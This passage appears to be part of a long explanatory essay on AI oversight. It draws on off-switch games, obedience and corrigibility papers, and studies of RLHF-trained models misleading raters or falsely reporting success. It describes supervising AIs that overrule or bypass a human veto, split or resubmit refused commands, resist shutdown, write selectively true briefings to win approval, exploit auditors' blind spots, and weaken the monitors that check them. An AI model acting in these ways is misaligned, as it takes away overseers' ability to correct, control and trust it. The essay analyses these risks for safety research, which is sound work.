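If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because she will allow the action if it helps her and stop it if it harms her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good, it loses nothing by waiting and learns from her decision whether it was right.

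The argument holds only if her decision to press the switch depends on how good or bad the action is. If she pressed it at random, the robot would have no reason to accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Most people's decisions are neither random nor perfectly reliable.

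A simplified version shows where the line falls. A coding agent proposes an action that is worth +10 to the company with probability p, where p is above 0.5, and −10 otherwise. The reviewer judges wrongly at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, and a refused action is worth 0. If the supervising AI defers to her, the company gains 10 when she allows a good action and loses 10 when she allows a bad one:

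deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

If it goes ahead whatever she says, the average result is:

acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

The supervising AI should defer only if her chance of being wrong, e, is lower than its own, 1 − p. A system that learns to defer makes the same comparison, but uses it to decide whom to ask, whereas the supervising AI may act against her answer.

Suppose the supervising AI estimates that p = 0.9 and e = 0.15. It will overrule her, which is the right choice if both estimates are correct. The table also shows what happens if p is really 0.6.

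| | If p is 0.9, as estimated | If p is really 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of overruling | 8 | 2 |
| Average result of deferring | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Chance that an action she refuses is harmful | 39% | 79% |

Overruling her gains 0.5 if the estimate is right and loses 2.5 if it is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, the supervising AI should be more than 83% sure of its estimate before overruling her. A well-designed system would already include this doubt in p. A system that doesn't account for the chance that its 0.9 should be 0.6 will overrule her every time they disagree.

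Whether to overrule her also depends on the stakes. With the original estimates, an action that she refuses still has a 61% chance of being good, so going ahead looks worthwhile if the possible gain and loss are equal. If the possible loss is more than about 1.6 times the gain, the supervising AI should accept her refusal, even though it is more likely to be right than she is. Deleting a production database almost always meets that condition. An urgent security patch may not, since leaving the hole open could do more harm than installing the patch.

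Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (how closely her decisions track value) − |μ| × (chance that she goes against the robot's best guess)

The first term is the benefit of learning from her, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss from interruptions that have nothing to do with whether the action is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which studies a later version of the game, likewise finds that when the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

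A system that is too uncertain can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

### The cost of obeying mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should sometimes disobey. In its model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The paper compares a robot that always obeys her with one that estimates what she wants from her orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate.

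If the second robot has a correct model of her and reasons perfectly, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two do equally well only if she makes no mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the second robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from her. In practice, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

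The company would waste effort if its AI supervisor obeyed every mistaken human decision. If the reviewer refuses a routine update because she misread the version number, someone has to redo the work the next day. Over thousands of decisions, obeying such mistakes could do more harm than occasionally overruling her when she was right.

But Milli and colleagues also simulated a robot whose model was missing some of the features the person cared about. It did worse than it could have by blindly obeying, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. Suppose the supervising AI's model includes storage costs and uptime but not lawsuits. The reviewer keeps refusing to delete old logs because the company's lawyers need them. The AI treats these refusals as mistakes, so it lowers its estimate of her reliability and becomes more willing to overrule her.

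Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features instead of too few.

They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. After each order, the robot works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If its model includes the right features, they almost always should. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't. Overall, they advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to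 follow orders, but should err towards obedience until their models are more reliable.

### When deference depends on a faulty estimate

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this kind of deference fails when people need it most. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants by interacting with her. A company wants to be able to shut a system down even if everything else has gone wrong. If the system obeys only because it has concluded that obeying is best, an error in that reasoning can also make it ignore a shutdown command.

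In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system scores the −50 as +54. A system with the error will always take the risky action, whatever the human says, because that action scores higher than the safe one in both cases. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and the action is harmful, the human loses 50, which is enough to make the system worse than useless on average, whatever instructions she gives.

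An off switch doesn't help if the system can decide whether to respond to it, because a system with the sign error has no reason to obey. Carey then considers a system hard-coded to shut down when told to. Now the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

The trial period suggested by Milli and colleagues doesn't fully answer this objection. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. During the trial, every action the human chooses looks to the system like the one it would have chosen, so its model appears perfect. When the trial ends, it starts doing harm. A supervising AI that recorded "archive" and "delete" as the same operation could pass a trial with the reviewer in the same way.

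Deference can also fail without any such error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the original game to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI may then have reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. The AI always defers to a human who is better informed than it is and never to one who is less informed. For example, a reviewer who reads a two-line summary of a task is less informed than a supervising AI that has read the full logs.

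*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that showing the reviewer more information doesn't always make the AI more willing to defer to her, and neither does giving the AI less. The company should still show her the relevant evidence because it improves her decisions, but this doesn't guarantee that the supervising AI will respect those decisions.

Milli and colleagues accept that today's models of people will be wrong, and Carey accepts that a system with a correct model would defer when it should. They still disagree about how to protect people from the model's errors. Milli and colleagues would improve the model and add checks that use it, while Carey wants a protection that works even if the model is badly wrong. Carey's approach seems safer for actions that could do serious harm, because neither the company nor the supervising AI can know in advance which errors the model contains.

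### Protecting a human veto

A protected veto forbids the supervising AI to take an action that an authorised person has refused, whatever the AI estimates about that person. In the worked example, the veto lowers the average value per action by 0.5 when the estimate is right and raises it by 2.5 when p is really 0.6. It also gives the company an answer if someone asks why an agent deleted a database after an engineer had said no.

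The rule needs to sit outside the supervising AI's own reasoning. Carey recommends a small, simple module whose code people could ideally verify, and sets three conditions for it:

1. The module can override the rest of the system.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

The company could largely meet the first condition with ordinary access controls. A separate program would hold the production database password and block any command the reviewer had rejected. The supervising AI would not have permission to change that program.

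The other two conditions are harder. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. The agent can be uncertain about what people want, as in the off-switch game. Developers can also adjust its rewards to make it indifferent to shutdown, or build it to act as if shutdown will never happen. Carey tests simple forms of the reward adjustment. If shutting down earns a large reward, the system shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the reward only makes up for what the system loses by shutting down, the system accepts shutdown as long as avoiding the switch would leave it worse off, but it resists once avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

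The company faces a version of this problem even if nobody designs the supervising AI to resist. The reviewer can veto only the actions that reach her. If the supervising AI rates her as unreliable, it may stop sending her deletions and approve them itself. An agent could also split a refused command into several smaller ones, or resubmit it when a different engineer is on duty. The veto therefore has to cover a command's effect as well as its wording, and some actions, such as deleting production data, should always go to a person. The supervising AI can still use its estimate of the reviewer's reliability to decide whether a second engineer should also check an action.

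Approvals don't need the same protection, since Tallinn and Ngo's principle of deference lets the supervising AI pause an approved action. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that receive unsafe orders, a robot whose supervisor asks it to lift a crate that is too heavy can decline and offer to bring a dolly. A supervising AI that doubts an approved deletion could similarly offer to make a backup first.

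A protected veto lets a tired or mistaken reviewer block an urgent security patch, and lets someone with a stolen password block every such patch. In these cases, the supervising AI should be able to alert a second person who has the authority to reverse the refusal. This takes longer than overruling the reviewer, and at night there may be nobody available. The company could therefore agree in advance on a short list of emergency measures, such as taking a vulnerable service offline, that the supervising AI may use without approval. These exceptions would not rely on the AI's estimate of whoever is on duty.

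The veto also does nothing about careless approvals, which are the more common problem if reviewers behave like Claude Code users, who approve nearly every permission prompt. It stops the supervising AI from discounting the reviewer's refusals, but the AI still chooses most of what she reads before she decides whether to refuse.

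## From predicting people to manipulating them

A supervising AI that can predict how the reviewer will react to a briefing can also pick the briefing that gets the reaction it wants. Suppose it drafts several versions, estimates how likely she is to approve after reading each one, and sends her the version with the highest score. If the company rewards it for approvals, perhaps because refusals slow the agents down, the score is:

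P(she approves | briefing, human model)

This score doesn't depend on whether the action is a good idea. The protected veto doesn't help either, because a briefing can be written so that the reviewer won't want to veto the action.

### Two briefings on one deletion

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the company's old backups to make room for tonight's release. A second set in another data centre failed its last integrity check and may be unusable. According to the supervising AI's model of the human reviewer, she believes the second set is fine, wants the release out tonight and tends to give way to senior colleagues. The AI could send her either of these briefings.

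| | Full briefing | Selective briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the deletion | Makes room for tonight's release | Makes room for tonight's release |
| Second set of backups | Failed its last check and may be unusable | Stored in another data centre |
| Further information | Repeating the check would delay the release by a day | The head of infrastructure approved the same clean-up last month |

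Both briefings contain only true statements, and both rely on the same estimate that she believes the second set works. The full briefing corrects that belief, while the selective one takes advantage of it.

Suppose she would approve 15% of the time after the full briefing and 90% of the time after the selective one. An on-time release is worth 1 to the company, but there is a 10% chance that the company will need the deleted backups, and lacking them would cost it 20. Approving is therefore worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average, and refusing is worth 0. An AI rewarded for approvals sends the selective briefing, while one rewarded for results sends the full briefing because it loses the company 0.15 on average instead of 0.90.

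Rewarding results isn't enough, though. If the AI estimates a 1% chance of needing the backups, it values the deletion at +0.8 and prefers the selective briefing, which is more likely to get the deletion approved. The estimate may be right, but if it is wrong, she will probably approve the deletion anyway.

If briefings that leave out bad news get approved more often, training on approvals will make such briefings more common, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. This can happen even if the AI never drafts several briefings and compares them.

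### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features:

- **Incentive.** Influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does, believes or prefers.
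- **Harm.** The influence leaves her worse off.

They don't combine these into a single definition. Some variations on the deletion show why that would be difficult.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI trained on approvals leaves out the failed check, and the company later needs the backups | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A length limit cuts the failed check from the briefing | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if the company needs the backups |
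| An AI trained on approvals leaves out the failed check, but nobody ever needs the backups | Yes | Probably | Yes | Disputed |
| An AI trained on approvals keeps reminding the reviewer that her colleagues are waiting | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, if she approves something harmful |

Intent is usually the hardest of the four to establish. Carroll and colleagues cite Henry Ashton's definition, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. It is hard to check what most language models foresee. A supervising AI with an explicit human model would be easier to check, because its logs might record that it predicted 90% approval for one briefing and 15% for the other.

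The company could also test for intent by changing the supervising AI's model of the reviewer while keeping the proposed action the same. For example, it could tell the AI that the reviewer doesn't care what senior colleagues think. If the briefing then stops mentioning the head of infrastructure and gives a different argument for approval, the AI probably chose its original facts deliberately.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one can also attribute intent to an AI based on its designers' intentions or its foreseeable effects, much as the law treats negligence. This matters because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques used "purposefully", as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains. At the company, it would shift attention from the AI's reasoning to whoever decided to reward approvals.

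Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* objects that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation and can work without being hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses on whether the objective is hidden from the user. The company could meet that concern by telling the reviewer that the supervising AI is rewarded for approvals, but she still wouldn't know about the failed check.

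A definition of manipulation that required harm would miss too many cases. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. A selective briefing would then be harmless whenever the deletion turned out well, even though the company would have lost its independent check on that decision. For oversight, it seems better to ask whether the briefing bypassed or exploited her judgement, whatever happened afterwards.

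Manipulation can also consist entirely of true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. A filter that checks each sentence of a briefing for accuracy would therefore miss manipulation through selective use of facts.

### Training on raters' approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They used a model of human judgements, in two versions, to reward the first. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

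The researchers then gave 35 paid readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The figures below show how often people accepted wrong outputs as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
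| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. The story model invented more convincing evidence and made fewer self-contradictory arguments. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

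In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the original study's code and found that the set-up had made it almost impossible for the model to succeed honestly. During training, the program cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question and the argument but none of the story, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The story model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly.

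Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, with no sign that the model was gaining reward by being less truthful. But they repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. Wen and colleagues responded that judges with limited information are a realistic part of the design.

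The original study is therefore weak evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead people. It better supports the narrower claim that training can make a model more persuasive when the reward cannot depend on the truth. A reviewer who sees only a two-line summary is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story. The supervising AI has read the logs, so it is better informed than the story model was. It can win approval honestly when an action is safe, so it has a reason to mislead the reviewer only when the action is risky.

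### Training on users' feedback

In one set of conversations from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give it negative feedback if it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training on this feedback, a model that had already been through safety training learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on without mentioning the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

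The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The company could get a similar result if it penalised only false statements in briefings.

Training also taught the chatbot to single out particular people. In another set of conversations, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

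Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. An audit at the company could easily miss the same problem. If 2% of the briefings went to a susceptible reviewer, an auditor who read 50 at random would see one of them on average, and it might contain nothing false. Comparing the briefings that different reviewers receive about similar actions would be better.

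The model's own explanations would also be unreliable. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A supervising AI might similarly explain that it left out the failed check to avoid alarming the reviewer.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results show what training on feedback can produce, but not how common it is. Earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such preference data can change a trained model's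 behavior.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model told the user that this was "incredibly powerful". Flattery is cruder than a selective briefing, and a reviewer would notice it more easily.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites tests by Google DeepMind in which models could sway people's decisions without detection.

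### How much personal detail adds

Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will score it, so it can learn only the tactics that work on average. A supervising AI with a profile of a particular reviewer could choose tactics to suit that person. How much more effective those tactics would be depends on how differently people respond to the same briefing.

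Suppose half of the company's reviewers respond mainly to seniority and half to deadlines. These approval rates are invented.

| Briefing | Reviewers who respond to seniority | Reviewers who respond to deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a senior colleague's approval | 90% | 40% |
| Stresses the deadline | 40% | 90% |
| Only leaves out the failed check | 85% | 85% |

If the AI can choose only between the first two briefings and knows nothing about the reviewer, it wins approval 65% of the time. A perfect profile raises this to 90%, but a profile that identifies her type correctly 60% of the time raises it to only 70%. Today's simulations of individuals are often not very accurate, so the gain from a profile could be modest.

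The third briefing gets 85% approval without any profile, because nearly everyone is more likely to approve when they don't know about the problem. In this example, deleting all the profiles would reduce the approval a manipulative AI gets by at most five percentage points. Limits on personal data can protect people with unusual weaknesses, such as the 2% in the therapy conversations, but they offer much less protection against tactics that work on almost anyone.

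A supervising AI could also learn about a reviewer from her answers. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that she responds to seniority and sends her three briefings that mention a senior colleague's approval. If she approves all three actions, that probability rises to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³), or about 92%. The probability that she approves the next action presented this way is then about 86%. A company that forbids stored profiles but keeps a log of briefings and answers would still have most of the information the AI needs to do this.

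Even a state model could be enough to manipulate a reviewer. Reviewers tend to catch less as a session goes on, so an AI rewarded for approvals could hold risky requests until the reviewer is tired, without changing its briefings. To detect this, the company would have to check whether risky requests arrive later in the day than safe ones.

A model's poor theory of mind offers little protection against manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the small model that did badly at predicting people's behaviour in the SimpleToM stories. Llama 3 8B still learned which answers won approval, because training can reinforce whatever works without the model reasoning about why.

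Explicit reasoning about other minds may not add much. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had language models bargain with each other over ten dollars in 2,700 simulated games. Models that reasoned about beliefs, desires and intentions initially seemed to behave more like people, but most of the reasoning method's effects disappeared in a stricter statistical analysis. No people took part, so the study provides little evidence of how well such reasoning would help a model influence a reviewer.

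The experiments with users are also weak evidence about the effects of months of contact. Carroll and colleagues expect systems that optimise over longer periods to have more opportunities to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to the limits of their training method. Unlike their chatbot, a supervising AI can also decide which reviewer sees a request, and its ratings determine how much that reviewer's answers count.

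### Removing the reward for influence

Carroll and colleagues describe a tool for finding incentives of this kind, called a causal influence diagram. It is a graph that shows a system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward the system is trained to maximise. For the supervising AI, part of it would look like this:

briefing → reviewer's beliefs → her decision → reward

The system has an incentive to influence a person's beliefs if its decision can affect those beliefs and they in turn affect its reward. It may not act on that incentive, for example because its training was too short for it to learn how.

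One remedy is to break the path, by no longer rewarding approvals, by penalising influence or by limiting what the AI can write. Another is to keep the reward but calculate it as if the briefing had no effect on her beliefs. This is a path-specific objective, because it counts only the reward that arrives by certain causal paths. If m is the briefing and m₀ is some standard briefing, the two ways of scoring are:

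ordinary score = expected reward, given m and her beliefs after reading m

path-specific score = expected reward, given m and the beliefs she would have had after reading m₀

Suppose she would approve the deletion 60% of the time after the standard briefing. The AI would then score 0.6 from her decision whether it sent the full or the selective briefing, so it would gain nothing by misleading her. It would also gain nothing by telling her about the failed check, because that too would influence her decision by changing her beliefs. If the score included a small penalty for reading time, the AI would send whichever briefing was shorter.

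The company therefore has to specify which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues borrow the term "delicate state" from Farquhar and colleagues for the parts of a person's state that a system should have no incentive to change. The company might count the reviewer's anxiety about deadlines and her deference to senior colleagues as delicate, but not her beliefs about the backups. The AI would then gain nothing by making her more anxious or deferential.

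The AI would still gain from leaving out the failed check, because the omission affects the reviewer's approval through a belief the AI is allowed to influence. The company also needs to reward the AI for making that belief accurate. It could score the briefings by how often reviewers decide correctly on planted actions. This would favour the full briefing, at least for the kinds of danger the company thought to plant.

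Choosing a standard briefing also involves a judgement about what is normal. The briefing could be the raw command, a colleague's summary or whatever the previous tool displayed, and each would leave the reviewer with different beliefs. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for recommender systems, where it's unclear what a user would have seen without the recommender.

Some researchers avoid these choices by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would rule out software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, since its whole purpose is to change what students believe. It would also rule out briefings, which have the same purpose.

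Reviewers could make some of these choices themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how they want a system to influence them, and ask afterwards whether they approve of the change. The company could ask its reviewers in advance which facts they always want to see. They would probably include a failed check on the remaining backups. But some of these preferences conflict with platforms' interests, and some would conflict with the company's, because a reviewer who wants to see every failed check will delay some releases.

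Even a well-chosen objective wouldn't guarantee honest briefings. Language models can imitate manipulative writing from their training data without being rewarded for it. A model may also represent people in ways that don't match the boxes in a diagram. As of 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work applying such diagrams to language models. The company would still have to test the briefings directly, for instance by changing the human model and checking whether the bad news disappears.

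## How human models weaken independent checks

To learn whether the supervising AI's briefings are honest, the company needs tests whose weak points the AI can't predict. Suppose an engineer reads a sample of briefings each month. If the AI has a model of her, it may be able to predict what she looks for, which makes a clean audit weaker evidence that the briefings are honest.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give this as their main reason for caution about AI that models people. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, but the argument also applies to much simpler systems.

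### What a passed audit is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AI system to design a new city's public transport. Engineers test it first on invented city data, then on more unusual data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Whether to trust them depends partly on whether the system models people. If it knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it can produce designs that appeal to the people auditing them more than they serve passengers. The audit may not reveal this, because the auditors use the same judgement that the system has learned to predict.

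Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of designs are good, and good designs pass the audit 90% of the time. Suppose also that knowledge of the auditors raises the pass rate for bad designs from 10% to 60%.

| Out of 100 designs | System doesn't know the auditors | System knows the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 18 | 18 |
| Bad designs that pass | 8 | 48 |
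| Chance that a passing design is good | 69% | 27% |

The argument depends on the system optimising, at least partly, for looking good. If the system had a human model but never used that model to choose or shape designs, bad designs would pass as rarely as before.

A little selection can produce the higher figure. Suppose that when the system can't find a good design, it drafts nine bad ones, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. It then submits one that its human model predicts will pass. If the predictions are perfect, it gets a bad design through 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

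The result would be different if good designs were easier to find. If each draft had a 20% chance of being good, and the system picked at random from those it expected to pass, a passing design would still be good 69% of the time. The audit would be redundant, because the system had in effect already run it, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise expect people to be fooled to the extent that bad designs that look good are easier to make than good ones.

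An accurate model of people's preferences might keep a system from fooling them, since people don't want to be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this relies heavily on the system having learned that particular preference correctly. An audit is supposed to catch cases where a system has learned a preference incorrectly.

They describe the problem using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling increases the mutual information between a system's outputs and the auditors' judgements. This measure is a little too broad, since competent designers and auditors will often agree simply because they both understand transport. An audit loses its independence when the system can predict the auditors' errors or makes the same ones.

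### When the audit shapes the system

Avoiding human models doesn't fully protect an audit. If the auditors reject a design, engineers will probably change the system and try again until a version passes. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation because the selection happens among versions of the system, whereas in in-loop optimisation the system itself does the selecting while it works. A bad system audited nine times, with ineffective repairs in between, would also have a 61% chance of passing at least once. But they consider the outer loop less worrying because its pressure is weaker. A system can compare nine drafts in minutes, while nine rounds of audit and repair might take months.

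They compare human modelling to studying past tests. A student's test score is good evidence of what she knows if she studied the material. If she studied past tests instead, the score better reflects how well she takes tests, and a very high score may add little evidence of what she knows.

AI companies already face the outer-loop problem. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticises the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions during training and used the results to decide how to train the model further. According to nostalgebraist, the released model might be the first version to pass those tests by luck, and might still fail similar tests that Anthropic didn't use to select it.

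Two researchers who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment disagreed with parts of this description. One said that the company hadn't iterated very hard against its alignment assessment, but accepted that many of the same dynamics would apply if it kept training until its best testers found nothing wrong. The other said that the team gave more attention to tests that had not guided training, though it had not kept any test entirely separate until the end. They also said that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. nostalgebraist suggests using some tests much less often, ideally only once, after all the other work. But if the model fails that test, the company will want to fix it, and the test will then have influenced training too.

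### Auditors the supervising AI already models

At the company, the engineer who audits the supervising AI may also review agents' actions. The AI then has a record of her strengths and weaknesses before the audit begins.

Suppose the supervising AI wrongly allows 20 harmful actions a month, half involving databases and half involving software packages. The engineer knows databases well, so her audit catches 80% of the database mistakes but only 20% of the package mistakes, or ten in total. The company uses her findings to retrain the AI, which becomes more careful with databases and less careful with packages. The next month it makes two database mistakes and 18 package mistakes, and she finds about five. She could reasonably report that the AI has halved its mistakes, even though the total is still 20.

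This can happen without the AI intending anything or understanding what she believes. A model of her track record is enough to make the problem worse, because the record that helps the supervising AI decide when to ask her also shows where she is likely to miss something. If the AI gains from passing audits, it can use that record to be careless where she is unlikely to notice.

Some checks don't depend on her judgement. The company can find out whether a backup works by restoring it, however convincing the briefing about it was. But no such test can show whether an agent's customer emails are tactful, so the company still needs a person's opinion for many decisions.

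### AI that helps build its own monitors

An audit can also lose its independence if an AI system helps build the tools that auditors use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one relies partly on human oversight. The reviewers object that if AI systems help write the monitors, evaluations and logging software that later check AI, there is a circular dependence, because oversight depends on the systems it is meant to constrain.

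A model that helps maintain a code-scanning tool could add a rule that skips certain folders, or slightly loosen the pass mark in a safety test. The change is small and might get through code review. Months later, the developer could use the weakened tools to evaluate a more capable model, which could then exploit the gap. Checking the tools with another AI-built tool doesn't solve the problem, because that tool could have been weakened in the same way.

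The reviewers consider this kind of deliberate sabotage low to moderate in plausibility, but rising. They consider gradual over-reliance highly plausible without strong oversight, even if the AI is well-intentioned, because staff may stop understanding the systems they are supposed to control. They don't claim that either has happened at DeepMind.

Using several monitors helps less if they share a blind spot. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If the second misses 80% of what the first misses, 8% will. At the company, this could happen if one model wrote both monitors, or if both were built on the same model. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models shared more errors with each other than with people, which is a reason to expect some overlap even between models from different companies.

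Anthropic met a version of this problem when, under time pressure, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, as *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* recounts. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", but largely discounted the risk because it had found no evidence of danger. That would be less reassuring if some of the evidence came from that infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the system card, that most of the card's contents come from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* says that the later model's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It adds that this doesn't show the model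 is unsafe, only that some of the conclusions are too confident.

Outside review can remove some of this circularity. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted several of the supporting claims and asked for deeper study of whether the model can tell when someone is testing it.

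### Faults and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that software faults are more dangerous in a system that has a model of what people value. Their toy example is a sign error, like Carey's, in a system that accidentally pursues some goal without limit. Reversing a goal about abstract puzzles produces another goal that has little to do with people, but reversing the goal of satisfying people's preferences produces a system that tries to frustrate them and can use its model to do so.

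At the company, a reversed sign in the supervising AI's model of the reviewer's state could cause the AI to send her difficult requests when she is most tired. Without that model, the same kind of fault couldn't cause this so reliably.

The best reply is that engineers would probably notice a complete reversal quickly, and that ignorance of people is dangerous too. A system can delete the only copy of someone's work because it doesn't know that anyone wants it. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is strongest for the very worst outcomes, which are hard to bring about without knowing what people care about, and weaker for ordinary accidents. They add that knowledge of people makes it easier for a faulty system to hide its activity or manipulate its overseers. Experiments with simulated users already provide some evidence of this risk.

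Outsiders could also control an AI that cares about what people value by threatening those things. For example, an attacker might tell the supervising AI that he will publish customers' medical records unless it lets a command through. A program that checks only whether the command has a valid approval would be unaffected by the threat. But he could make the same threat to the reviewer, who also cares about the customers, so removing human values from the AI wouldn't eliminate the risk. The company could instead forbid the AI to make exceptions in response to threats and have it alert the security team.

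### Simulated people and unplanned agents

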